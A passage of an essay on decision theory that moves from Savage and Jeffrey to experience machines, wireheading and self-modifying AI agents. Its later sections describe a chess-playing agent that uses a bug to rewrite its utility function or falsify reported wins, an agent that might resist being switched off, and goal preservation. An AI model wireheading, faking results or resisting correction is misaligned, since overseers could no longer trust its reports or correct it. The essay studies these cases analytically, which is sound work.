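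Gaifman and Liu's own repair is more attractive. They prove that for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences, Savage's method needs just two constant acts, one better than the other. Suppose the woman has two prizes in mind, one exactly as good to her as the trusted friend and the other exactly as bad as the exposed fraud. The value of these prizes has nothing to do with her friend, so she never has to imagine a loyal traitor. We can use bets on the prizes to find her probabilities. To find the utility of another act, such as keeping a friend who seems loyal, we look for an event that makes her indifferent between that act and a bet that pays the good prize if the event happens and the bad one otherwise. If the event has a probability of 80 percent, the act has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the 8 above.

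But she must still rank some strange acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that Savage's theory requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, including an act that brings nuclear war in rainy weather and an alien attack in dry weather. Gaifman and Liu shrink the set of acts considerably, but they keep the idea that an agent compares acts by assigning consequences to states.

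### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey abandoned Savage's distinction between acts, states and consequences in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and treated them all as propositions. As Levi (2011) puts the complaint in *Feasibility*, Savage's ontology "insists on trinitarianism where monotheism should do". Because acts are propositions in Jeffrey's theory, "I confide in my friend" has a probability and a desirability, just as "he is loyal" does.

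In Jeffrey's decision theory, any combination of propositions has a utility, including "he is loyal and I will never find out". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of the theory that an agent can have beliefs about herself in the same framework as her beliefs about everything else. An agent who values unseen facts can therefore evaluate a fact together with her ignorance of it.

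Jeffrey's theory does not need constant acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that other theories build gambles by attaching outcomes to arbitrary events, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Coins don't control the weather, so a person considering this gamble has to imagine a world with different causal laws. Jeffrey combines propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability it already has.

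His formula says how. Suppose that A can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which can't both hold. Then

Des(A) = [P(A₁) × Des(A₁) + P(A₂) × Des(A₂)] / P(A)

The desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given A. If the woman gives the trusted friend a probability of 1/2 and each of the other three worlds 1/6, then "he seems loyal" has a probability of 2/3, and its desirability is

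(1/2 × 10 + 1/6 × 2) / (2/3) = 8

The table gives her other desirabilities, along with those of two simpler people who have the same beliefs. One gives a world 10 if her friend is loyal and 0 if he isn't. The other gives it 10 if he seems loyal and 0 if he doesn't.

| Proposition | The woman | Cares only whether he is loyal | Cares only whether he seems loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| he is loyal | 9.25 | 10 | 7.5 |
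| he is disloyal | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| he seems loyal | 8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| he seems disloyal | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| he is loyal and seems so | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| he is disloyal but seems loyal | 2 | 0 | 10 |

All three would be glad to learn either that he is loyal or that he seems loyal. The person who cares only about appearances welcomes his loyalty because loyal people tend to seem loyal, and the person who cares only about loyalty welcomes the appearance as evidence. Asking someone whether she wants a loyal friend therefore won't reveal which kind of person she is. To find out, we have to hold the appearance fixed and compare the last two rows.

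The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes desirability from intrinsic value. How desirable you find a very large flat depends on what its size suggests about the rent, whereas the intrinsic value of the size is what it adds when location and cost stay the same. For the person in the middle column, the appearance of loyalty has no intrinsic value, although its desirability of 7.5 is well above the 5 she gives to his seeming disloyal.

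Even the woman's original four numbers are averages of this kind. Broome explains that the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied, let us divide any proposition further. A refreshing swim with friends might or might not end in cramp, and a cramp might or might not end in drowning. The trusted friend might move abroad next year. Every proposition's value depends on beliefs about what else might be true, and the theory never needs to assign a utility to a completely specified world. This should be acceptable to Abram Demski, an AI researcher who argues against defining utility over worlds.

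Bolker's main axiom is that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must lie between them in the person's ranking. The woman's 9.25 for "he is loyal" falls between her 10 for the trusted friend and her 7 for the wronged one. Broome notes that this averaging axiom is much weaker than independence, which many people reject. But her preferences determine her utilities less precisely than in the other theories. Jeffrey's theory also leaves propositions she considers impossible out of her ranking, so if she were absolutely certain that her friend was loyal, it couldn't represent her as preferring him to a fraud.

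Causal decision theorists raise a different objection, that the action which would be the best news isn't always the best thing to do. Broome thinks they may be right about Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but that their objection doesn't damage it as a theory of valuation. If he is right, the objection doesn't affect whether someone can coherently value a fact she will never observe, since that is a question about valuation.

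### Does every action maximise something?

If utility can depend on anything, the theory may seem to rule out no behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to the argument that advanced AI systems would have to pursue goals because they would be coherent. His reasoning, which appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. A robot that twitches at random would then be a perfect maximiser. So would a man who pays to swap his hat for a scarf, the scarf for gloves and the gloves for his old hat, provided he wanted to make the round trip.

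The natural remedy is to define utility over momentary states of the world, so that the man counts as ending up where he started, minus the fees. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that this rules out reasonable aims that extend over time. The woman's aim that her friend never betray her may be one of them. By the time she dies, an old betrayal may have left no trace, so the state of the world on that day wouldn't determine whether she got what she wanted.

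If any behaviour can count as coherent, so can the woman's. This objection therefore doesn't show that she is incoherent, but it does suggest that calling her coherent is little praise, and that we can't tell what she values from a record of her behaviour.

Philosophers have had a version of this argument for decades. People often prefer a sure $1,000 to a gamble in ways that no utility function over amounts of money can represent. A utility function can represent these preferences if we count "$1,000 for certain" and "$1,000 from a lucky gamble" as different outcomes. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, reports that Lara Buchak, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin object that unlimited redescription makes utility theory trivial. In 1991, Broome proposed limiting it by distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to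 prefer one to the other. Johan Gustafsson suggested something similar in 2022.

Under Broome's rule, the trusted friend and the undetected fraud count as two outcomes if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and as one outcome if it is not. A hedonist who thinks it irrational to care about anything besides experience will treat them as one, and the woman's preference will then violate the theory. But that conclusion comes from the hedonist's assumption that only experience is worth caring about, which is what he needed to prove, and not from the axioms.

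Schwarz rejects such limits. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x anyway. She chooses x over y, and would pay to get it. It is odd to say that her utility function gives x and y the same value and that she is acting against her own desires. Schwarz says instead that she does what she should, given her desires, and that the desire itself is at fault. He accepts that any behaviour fits the theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. This seems right to me as an account of what the theory is for, though explanations of behaviour must then rely on what we independently know about people's desires.

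Another reply is to coarsen the outcomes by grouping together histories that differ only in ways nobody cares about. The twitching robot then no longer counts as a maximiser, because its exact sequence of twitches falls into the same group as many others. This works only if we choose the groups well. If we group histories by what the agent observes, the undetected fraud falls into the same group as the trusted friend, and we have ruled out the woman's preference without argument.

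Once we have fixed the outcomes, however, the axioms do rule out some preferences. Somebody who prefers the trusted friend to the wronged friend, the wronged friend to the undetected fraud, and the undetected fraud to the trusted friend violates transitivity. With those preferences, she can avoid the violation only by changing the list of outcomes. The axioms also apply to all her preferences, including those about choices she will never face, but her behaviour reveals only a few of them. Easwaran (2014) explains in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that, on the orthodox view, probabilities and utilities are only mathematical constructs built from preferences. Easwaran instead develops a theory that starts from probabilities and utilities and derives what a person ought to prefer. On either view, two people can behave alike for a lifetime and still want different things, because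 they would have chosen differently from each other in a choice they never faced.

In the dispute over AI, Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure towards goals is real even if it falls short of a logical implication. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Neither reply depends on whether the goals concern the world or the agent's own observations.

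### Paying for what you will never check

The right offer would change a fact without changing what the agent observes. Suppose the woman's friend will always seem loyal, and she is 75 percent confident that he is. A rival has been offering him money for her secrets. She can secretly pay the rival to stop, which would guarantee that her friend never betrays her. She will never learn what he would have done, and she will then take a drug that makes her forget the payment.

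Without the payment, her expected utility is 8. With it, she is sure to have the trusted friend, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2 points of utility in other things. Someone who cares only whether the friend seems loyal gets 10 either way and should pay nothing.

Neither paying to improve appearances nor refusing to investigate would prove that the woman cares only about appearances. She might pay an acting coach to make her friend more convincing because she gives appearances some weight alongside loyalty. Now suppose a detective could tell her the truth, but she could do nothing with the information. If she hired him, she would have a 75 percent chance of keeping the trusted friend and a 25 percent chance of exposing a fraud, for an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. Her expected utility without the detective is 8, so she should turn him down, even though she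 cares far more about loyalty than about its appearance. If he works for free, she should hire him only if exposing the fraud would let her make a new start worth more than 2.

A willingness to pay for the unseen fact isn't conclusive either. She might enjoy a warm glow when she pays the rival, before the drug takes effect. Or she might hate to see herself refuse, and a utility function over observations can always include a penalty for that.

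Varying the offer makes such explanations less plausible. If the sacrifice would raise the chance of loyalty only from 75 to 87.5 percent, she should give up at most 1 point. If she started out 50 percent confident of his loyalty, she should give up at most 4 points to make it certain. A single fixed penalty can't produce this pattern. A warm glow could, but only if it grew in exact proportion to the chance that her sacrifice keeps her friend loyal, and it is hard to see why it would unless she already wanted him to be loyal.

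An experimenter could also offer the woman a pill, at half the price of paying the rival, that gives her the same glow, followed by the same forgetting, but does nothing about the rival. Someone who wants only the experience should take the pill, but the woman should pay the rival, as long as the extra money is worth no more than 2 points of utility to her and she cares about the glow no more than any other passing pleasure.

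## How an agent weighs the offer to enter

A botanist is trying to save a rare orchid from extinction when someone offers to let her spend the rest of her life in an experience machine. She wants the orchid to survive whether or not she ever hears about it, and she also values her own pleasure. Her utility is 10 if the orchid survives and 0 if it doesn't, plus a number for the pleasure in her life.

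If she stays outside, the orchid has a 40 percent chance of surviving and her pleasure will be 2. If she enters, the orchid will certainly die out, because nobody else will look after it. Her pleasure will be 3, and she will forget the offer. The machine will show her a hillside covered in orchids, and she will be 99 percent confident that her project has succeeded.

### Two ways to score the machine

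She could ask how good things will be, judging by what she believes now. Call this the present-estimate rule. She picks the action a with the highest

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × u(w)

where w runs over the possible worlds and the bar means "given". This is ordinary expected utility. Staying is worth 0.4 × 10 + 2 = 6, entering is worth 0 × 10 + 3 = 3, and she stays.

Or she could ask how good she will later think things are. Under this future-estimate rule, she picks the action with the highest

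F(a) = Σ P(w | a) × L(a, w), where L(a, w) = Σ Q(v) × u(v)

L is the estimate she will make later if she does a and the actual world is w. Q is the set of probabilities she will assign by then to the worlds v that she thinks possible. In the tank, she will assign a probability of 0.99 to the orchid's survival, so entering scores 0.99 × 10 + 3 = 12.9.

| | Stay | Enter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
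| Present-estimate rule | 6 | 3 | stay |
| Future-estimate rule | 6 | 12.9 | enter |

Both rows use the same utility function, in which the orchid counts for far more than the pleasure. To predict an agent's answer to the offer, we therefore need to know both what it values and whether it scores the options using its present beliefs or the ones it will end up with.

Wireheading means raising the signal that is meant to measure success without achieving that success. Tomasik (2014) tentatively suggests that an agent will wirehead if it maximises utility as evaluated after the action, and will avoid it if it maximises utility as evaluated beforehand. His version of the experience machine makes its user believe that she, her family and the world are all perfectly happy. A mother who also cares how her children actually fare would be untroubled once inside, but she decides before entering.

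The future-estimate rule differs from hedonism. A hedonist offered the botanist's choice would enter, because the machine gives a pleasure of 3 and staying out gives 2. If the machine's pleasure were only 1, the hedonist would stay out, but a botanist following the future-estimate rule would still enter, for a score of 10.9. She would even accept a life of mild misery, with a pleasure of −3, in order to believe that the orchid is alive, because 9.9 − 3 = 6.9 is still more than 6.

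The present-estimate rule allows an agent to enter the machine in some cases. If the machine's pleasure exceeded 6, a botanist following the rule would go in, knowing that the orchid would die. At a pleasure of 3, she would go in if the orchid's chances outside fell below 10 percent, or if a colleague could take over the project and had a better than 30 percent chance of saving the orchid.

The colleague helps only if the botanist doesn't need to witness the result. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky says that a discovery has its full value for him only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it, and that he wouldn't value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in an empty room. If the botanist thought the same about orchids, her colleague's delight would be enough. But if she needed to see the real orchids herself, her colleague's success would be worth nothing to her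 in the tank, where she would see only simulated ones. Yudkowsky also says he would refuse to live in a simulation even if he could take a pill to forget it was simulated. Under the present-estimate rule, the pill makes no difference, because the orchid would still be dead even if the botanist forgot that it had died.

### Why the rules usually agree

Suppose the botanist stays and plants her last seeds, which have an even chance of sprouting well in spring. If they do, the orchid's chance of survival rises to 70 percent, and if they don't, it falls to 10 percent. Her estimate will then be 9 after a good spring and 3 after a bad one, which average 6. Once the orchid's fate is clear, her estimate will be 12 with a probability of 0.4 and 2 with a probability of 0.6, which again average 6.

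This is the law of total expectation. Let e be any evidence she might receive after doing a, and suppose that she updates honestly, so that her later probability for w is P(w | a, e). The average of her later estimates is

Σₑ P(e | a) × [Σ P(w | a, e) × u(w)] = Σ P(w | a) × u(w) = EU(a)

The first equality holds because P(e | a) × P(w | a, e) is the probability that w and e are both true, given a. Summing this over every possible e gives the probability of w given a. So as long as she expects to update honestly, F(a) equals EU(a), and she can't raise her average later estimate by choosing what to look at.

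In the tank, she doesn't update her beliefs correctly. Given everything she knows at the door, including where the hillside comes from, seeing it should leave the orchid's chance at 0, but the machine makes her believe it is 0.99. This adds 9.9 to her later estimate of utility without changing the expected utility of entering.

Standard models of choice assume a clean boundary between agent and environment, as Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* (2019), so they leave little room for an action that alters the agent's own brain. A real agent has to reason about itself as part of the physical world. Electrodes can change the botanist's brain just as a spade can change the hillside, and she has to predict the effects of both.

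Philosophers use the term "reflection" for the principle that an agent should trust her later beliefs. If she supposes that she will be 70 percent confident of a claim in the spring, she should be 70 percent confident of it now on that supposition. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a similar principle for desires, which says that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision.

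*Desire Reflection*, a post on the philosophy blog umsu.de, derives the principle for desires from the one for beliefs. Suppose that after learning something new, the botanist will value an option at x. Some group of possible evidence contains everything that would lead her to that value. She will later be certain that she has received something in the group, so by reflection for beliefs she should be certain of it now, on the same supposition. Given that she receives something in the group, the option is worth x by definition. The proof works only under what the post calls "no-knocks-on-the-head" constraints, which roughly mean that only new information changes her mind. The experience machine violates these constraints because it changes her mind in other ways.

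Regret is a poor guide to whether to enter the machine for the same reason. If the botanist enters, she will never regret it. If she stays, there is a 60 percent chance that the orchid will die anyway, leaving her with 2 points instead of the machine's 3. She is therefore more likely to regret staying than entering, but staying is still the better choice by her own values, because it gives her 9 points more than entering if the orchid lives and only 1 point less if it dies.

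With some effort, people can corrupt their later beliefs without electrodes. Tomasik points out that an animal running from a predator can't simply tell itself that it is relaxing on a beach. But a person can join a cult expecting its members to win her over, or turn to her favourite news source to have an unwelcome report debunked. If she knows that the source would debunk the report whether or not it was true, the debunking is no evidence. If she follows the future-estimate rule, she has a reason to read the debunking only if she expects it to persuade her more than she now thinks it should.

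### Must an agent chase a number in its own head?

A common objection in discussions of AI is that the present-estimate rule is an illusion. An agent has only its sensor data and memory, so any number it computes is a function of its internal state, and it takes the action with the highest number. It seems to follow that every agent is really trying to maximise an internal signal, and would tamper with that signal if it could.

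Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* is a post about giving an idealised AI a utility function in place of a reward signal. One of the agents in the post scores its life by whatever utility function it has at the end, and Heinisch concludes that this agent will wirehead whenever it can. A commenter replied that every agent will. The commenter argued that a machine must compute its measure of success, whether we call it a reward or a utility, and will change that measure if it has the physical means and learns that doing so would raise it. According to the commenter, humans escape only because the skull protects the brain and because we don't know what we are missing.

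The objection is right that the botanist does all her calculations in her head. She works out that staying is worth 6 and entering is worth 3, so she stays. She doesn't consider the 12.9 that she would work out in the tank, because that number would matter to her only if she followed the future-estimate rule. Agents calculate internally under either rule, so doing so doesn't show which rule an agent follows or that its goal is internal too.

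In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only because she wants to believe he is doing well. Someone replies that she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which would leave her with no beliefs at all. The philosopher then says that she valued that choice above the others because of the feeling of importance she attached to it.

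Yudkowsky compares this answer to a type error in a computer program, because it confuses the utility of outcomes with the expected utility of actions. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility whatever it cares about, so we can't conclude from this that it cares only about its own mind. The mother would be aiming at the belief that her son is alive only if her utility function gave a high value to her having that belief.

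When the botanist decides whether to enter, she has to use her model of the world to predict her future confidence, just as she does to predict whether an orchid will live. The electrodes might fail, and so might the seeds. So the objection is also wrong to assume that an agent can aim at its own future estimates more directly than at orchids. If relying on a model prevented her from aiming at a living orchid, it would equally prevent her from aiming at a high estimate next year.

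In 1726, Bishop Joseph Butler answered an older form of the objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, this was the argument that all desires are selfish because each belongs to the person who has it, and its satisfaction is her own pleasure. The argument conflates two meanings of "satisfaction", which Bernard Williams later separated as "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, distinguishes the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, the thing it aims at. Here the botanist is the subject and the orchid's survival is the object. If the orchid recovers after she dies in despair, her desire is satisfied although she never felt satisfied. The tank would make her feel satisfied without fulfilling that desire.

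Butler also argued that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on having wanted it. Likewise, the tank's simulated hillside would raise the botanist's estimate by 9.9 only because she gives a living orchid a utility of 10. If she cared only about her own later estimates, it is hard to say what she would be estimating.

An egoist can accept most of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of egoism explains, he can grant that people desire particular things, such as playing hockey, and still hold that satisfying those desires is part of their own welfare. But if satisfying a desire means fulfilling it, the botanist loses that satisfaction by entering, so this egoist should advise her to stay out for her own good.

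None of this proves that any particular person follows the present-estimate rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln saved some piglets from drowning and said he did it only for his own peace of mind. If that was true, a drug that made him forget the piglets would have served him just as well. There may be people like that, and someone could certainly build such a machine. But showing that a particular agent is like that requires evidence about that agent, and the fact that it computes is not such evidence.

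### Mistakes about what is real

The objection is still partly right, because the present-estimate rule uses the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a salesman tells the botanist that his company looks after its customers' unfinished projects, and she comes to think there is a 50 percent chance that it will save the orchid. She now estimates that entering is worth 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8, so she goes in, and the orchid dies. She chose wrongly because of a false belief, even though she had the right goal. Tomasik accepts that an AI with goals about the outside world could wirehead by accident in this way, through a bad belief update or because it failed to realise that a change to itself would corrupt its goals. He calls his argument speculative and says that he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves.

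Another commenter on Heinisch's post asked how anyone could tell a machine the difference between real and apparent utility when it has only sensory data. The botanist faces a mild version of this problem outside the tank. If someone planted perfect plastic orchids on the hillside, she would count them as survivors until she touched one. If they passed every test she could ever run, her utility function would still distinguish them from living ones, but she would have to rely on what she knew about how they got there to tell which were which.

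Before she enters the machine, she knows that it will produce the simulated orchids. Real and apparent success will look the same to her once she is inside, but she can tell them apart now because she can see the tank and has heard what it does. The present-estimate rule protects her as long as she recognises that the offer is for simulated success, but it gives her much less protection against a deception she hasn't been told about.

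The commenter who expected every agent to wirehead also claimed that anyone who pressed a button wired to the brain's reward centre a few times would become too addicted to stop. That may well be true, but it concerns what people would do after pressing the button. Someone who believes it and wants to save an orchid has an excellent reason never to press the button.

### Good news and false news

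David Lewis objected that Jeffrey's decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which an agent prefers good news to good results. His objection resembles a complaint about the future-estimate rule, but the fault is different.

In Jeffrey's theory, the best-known form of evidential decision theory, P(w | a) is the probability of w once the agent learns that she does a. In causal decision theory, the probabilities depend on an act only through what the act causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the causal theory as advice to improve the world you are in and the evidential theory as advice to give yourself good news about it.

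The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a laboratory has tested whether the botanist's last seeds are alive and sent her the result in a sealed envelope. Careful botanists tend to have living seeds and to polish their microscopes. Among botanists who polish their microscopes the night before opening the envelope, 80 percent have living seeds, compared with 30 percent of the others. Living seeds have a value of 10 to her, and a dull evening of polishing has a value of −1.

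If she uses these figures, the evidential theory values polishing the microscope at 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and not polishing it at 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it recommends polishing. But the seeds are already alive or dead. If p is her probability that they are alive, the causal theory values polishing at 10p − 1 and not polishing at 10p, so it recommends not polishing. Lewis calls cases with this structure Newcomb problems and says the evidential theory gives the wrong answer in them. But if she already knows how careful she has been with her seeds, polishing may give her no further evidence about them, and then the evidential theory also recommends not polishing.

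Whatever we think of the microscope, under the evidential theory she should stay out of the experience machine. Learning that she is about to enter is terrible news about the orchid, since P(survives | enter) = 0. Evidential and causal decision theorists both get 6 for staying and 3 for entering. The evidential theory favors acts that are good news by her present standards of evidence, while the future-estimate rule favors acts after which she will believe good news, even if she knows now that the news will be false.

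These questions are separate, so an agent can answer them in any combination. The future estimates in the following table are those she will make after opening the envelope.

| Probabilities | Rule | Polishes the microscope? | Enters the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal | present estimate | no | no |
| evidential | present estimate | yes | no |
| causal | future estimate | no | yes |
| evidential | future estimate | yes | yes |

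The timing of the future estimate matters in the third row. If only her confidence at bedtime counts, while the envelope is still sealed, a causal agent would polish too, because polishing makes her more confident that evening. This is consistent with the law of total expectation, because the law averages over the probabilities given the act, while a causal agent ignores the part of those probabilities that comes from the act being only a sign of the outcome.

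Arntzenius argues that the evidential theory violates his no-regrets principle for desires and that standard causal theory doesn't. According to *Desire Reflection*, this would be surprising, because the principle follows so directly from reflection for beliefs. The published abstract of *No Regrets* calls both theories unsatisfactory. The botanist doesn't need to settle this dispute, since entering the machine both causes and indicates the orchid's extinction. As Gallow puts it, the causal theorist's solution is to manage no news at all, but that would not protect someone who wanted false beliefs for their own sake. She could enter the machine on sound causal grounds, because it causes those beliefs.

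### If she may already be in a machine

So far the botanist has been sure that her hillside is real. Suppose instead that she gives a probability of d to being in a machine already. If she is, her orchid is beyond saving, whatever she does. Staying then has an expected utility of

(1 − d) × 0.4 × 10 + 2 = 6 − 4d

while entering the new machine is still worth 3. A 10 percent suspicion lowers the value of staying from 6 to 5.6, and she should refuse the offer unless d exceeds 75 percent. She doesn't have to prove that the world is real before she can act for its sake. In the case where she is already deceived, both options do equally little for the orchid, so only the other case can give her a reason to stay on its account.

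Someone who cares only about pleasure and seeming to save the orchid can ignore d, because her experiences will have the same value to her whether or not she is deceived. The possibility of deception matters to the botanist's calculation because she wants to actually save the orchid, and she won't have done so if she is deceived.

Evidence about d is hard to come by. If the machine imitates an ordinary life perfectly, with the same mixture of luck and failure, then everything she sees is equally likely inside and outside, and her suspicion should stay where it started. But people would choose experience machines for their successes. Suppose projects appear to succeed 99 percent of the time inside and 40 percent of the time outside, and she starts with d at 1 percent. After one success, d rises to

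(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.024

After ten successes in a row, the probability that a user is in the machine is about 99 percent. A user who reasons well and remembers that such machines exist will therefore grow suspicious of her success. To keep her confident that it is real, the machine would have to interfere with her reasoning as well as her memory, or include some convincing failures.

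She might give up some utility for a test that reveals whether she is in a machine. If d is 50 percent and she has no test, she stays, for an expected utility of 4. With the test, she stays if her world is real (utility 6) and takes the new machine if it isn't (utility 3), for an average of 4.5, so she should give up at most half a point for the test. If d is 10 percent, she gets 5.6 without the test and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7 with it, so she should give up at most a tenth of a point. An agent following the future-estimate rule would value a genuine test in the same way, since genuine evidence can't lower the average of its later estimates. It would turn the test down only if it could instead take a fake one that gave a favorable result.

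A botanist who is already inside a machine and doesn't suspect it may turn down a second machine, offered to her within the simulation, for the sake of orchids that don't exist. Her refusal achieves nothing because she is mistaken about her situation, but it is coherent, and her utility still depends on the real orchid.

Now suppose she learns the truth and can leave, but the orchid died while she was in the tank. Life outside offers a pleasure of 2 and life inside offers 3, so she should stay if there is nothing left outside that she wants to save. This is consistent with her refusal to enter, because the orchid was alive when she refused. Some of De Brigard's students who chose to stay in the machine may have reasoned similarly, without any attachment to the familiar. If there were another orchid outside that she valued as highly as the first, she should leave if she had a better than 10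 percent chance of saving it.

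## When the machine also changes what the agent wants

The botanist refuses the experience machine because the orchid would die while she believed it was alive. In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a different device, minor brain surgery that leaves a person's beliefs accurate but makes her want everything that happens. Afterwards she returns to her ordinary life and likes everything about the world, but she also stops trying to change anything and sinks into lethargy.

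Preferring real outcomes to apparent ones doesn't settle whether the botanist should have the surgery. Afterwards, she would stop tending the orchid, it would die out, and she would know this and be glad. Her new desires would really be fulfilled. To reject the surgery, she has to judge the result by her current utility function, not the one the surgeon would give her.

As before, staying as she is has an expected utility of 6, from a 40 percent chance that the orchid survives and a pleasure of 2. Suppose the surgery would raise her pleasure to 3 and make her give the orchid's extinction the 10 points she now gives its survival. It would also stop her from tending the orchid, which would then go extinct. By her future desires, the surgery is worth 10 + 3 = 13. By her present desires, it is worth 0 + 3 = 3. If she used her present desires but forgot that she would stop tending the orchid,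 she would wrongly value the surgery at 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7.

| Desires used for scoring | Predicts that she will stop tending? | Stay as she is | Have surgery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future | makes no difference | 6 | 13 | surgery |
| present | no | 6 | 7 | surgery |
| present | yes | 6 | 3 | stay |

Scoring by her future beliefs alone wouldn't favour the surgery, because she will know that the orchid is dead.

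*The Desire Machine* targets desire-based theories of well-being, which seem to answer the experience machine objection well but appear to recommend the surgery. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that even the answer to the experience machine fails, and that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. Anyone modelling the botanist's choice can leave the nature of well-being open, but still has to specify which desires to use when scoring the outcomes.

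### Three ways to score a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mathematically defines three kinds of artificial agent, which correspond to the table's three rows. At each step, the agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing the one it already has. In a variant of the model, the agent directly chooses its next policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

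Let hₖ be everything the agent has done and observed up to step k, and let uₖ be its utility function at step k, which gives each step a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At the first step, the three agents score their plans as follows.

Hedonistic: E_same[u₂(h₁) + γ u₃(h₂) + γ² u₄(h₃) + …]

Ignorant: E_same[u₁(h₁) + γ u₁(h₂) + γ² u₁(h₃) + …]

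Realistic: E_changed[u₁(h₁) + γ u₁(h₂) + γ² u₁(h₃) + …]

E_same averages over futures in which the agent's present policy keeps choosing its actions. E_changed averages over futures in which each action comes from whatever policy the agent has by then. So the hedonistic agent scores each step by the goals it will have after that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both score steps by their present goals, but only the realistic agent predicts how its behaviour will change.

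Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The hedonistic agent types the command because doing so guarantees the maximum possible score, however badly the agent then plays. Each step's utility is at most 1, so that maximum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. At worst, the agent would afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, and its designers might struggle to stop it. It might equally not care whether they switched it off.

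The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it may wreck itself by accident. The botanist made the same mistake in the middle row of the table, where one extra point of pleasure was enough to make her choose the surgery.

The realistic agent predicts that its successor would be content with any move and would therefore lose games. That is a bad result by the agent's present goals, so it doesn't type the command.

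### When an agent leaves its goals alone

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system pursue it too. Everitt and his co-authors prove a version of this, but only for realistic agents. If the agent's first policy maximises the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the first policy's, judged by the original utility function.

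The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor would lower its expected utility, as measured by its original utility function. Keeping its present policy would avoid this loss, so it rejects the successor. The same argument applies at the next step.

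The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty might prevent these improvements. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. According to Everitt and colleagues, that proof established only that some optimal policy avoids modification, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

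The theorem makes some strong assumptions. The agent must know exactly what each modification would do to it. Its utility function must not reward or punish self-modification itself, and its observations must depend on what it does in the world, not on how it has altered itself. The guarantee also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a successor might have absurd plans for situations that never arise.

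The assumption about observations fails when others can see an agent's goals and respond to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. Suppose a landowner is an excellent judge of character and will let the botanist onto his hillside only if she sincerely cares about his sheep. If a pill could make her care about them, and she would still look after the orchid, taking the pill would serve her present desires. Scoring by present goals therefore protects those goals only to the extent that changing them would make them harder to achieve.

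Many learning systems don't meet the conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free systems, which learn how well actions tend to turn out without modelling the world, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates value as if the system will act optimally from now on, even if it won't, so it fails to predict how a modification would change later behaviour. A system might also learn a utility function that rates self-modification highly.

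Even an agent of the realistic kind may lose its goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which such an agent fails to preserve its reward function. The agent has reason to preserve it because a successor with other goals would take worse actions, so it has little reason to do so when the successor would act in much the same way.

The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess agent from hacking the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The agent's utility function would stay the same, but it would be scoring false data.

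### A game against one's later self

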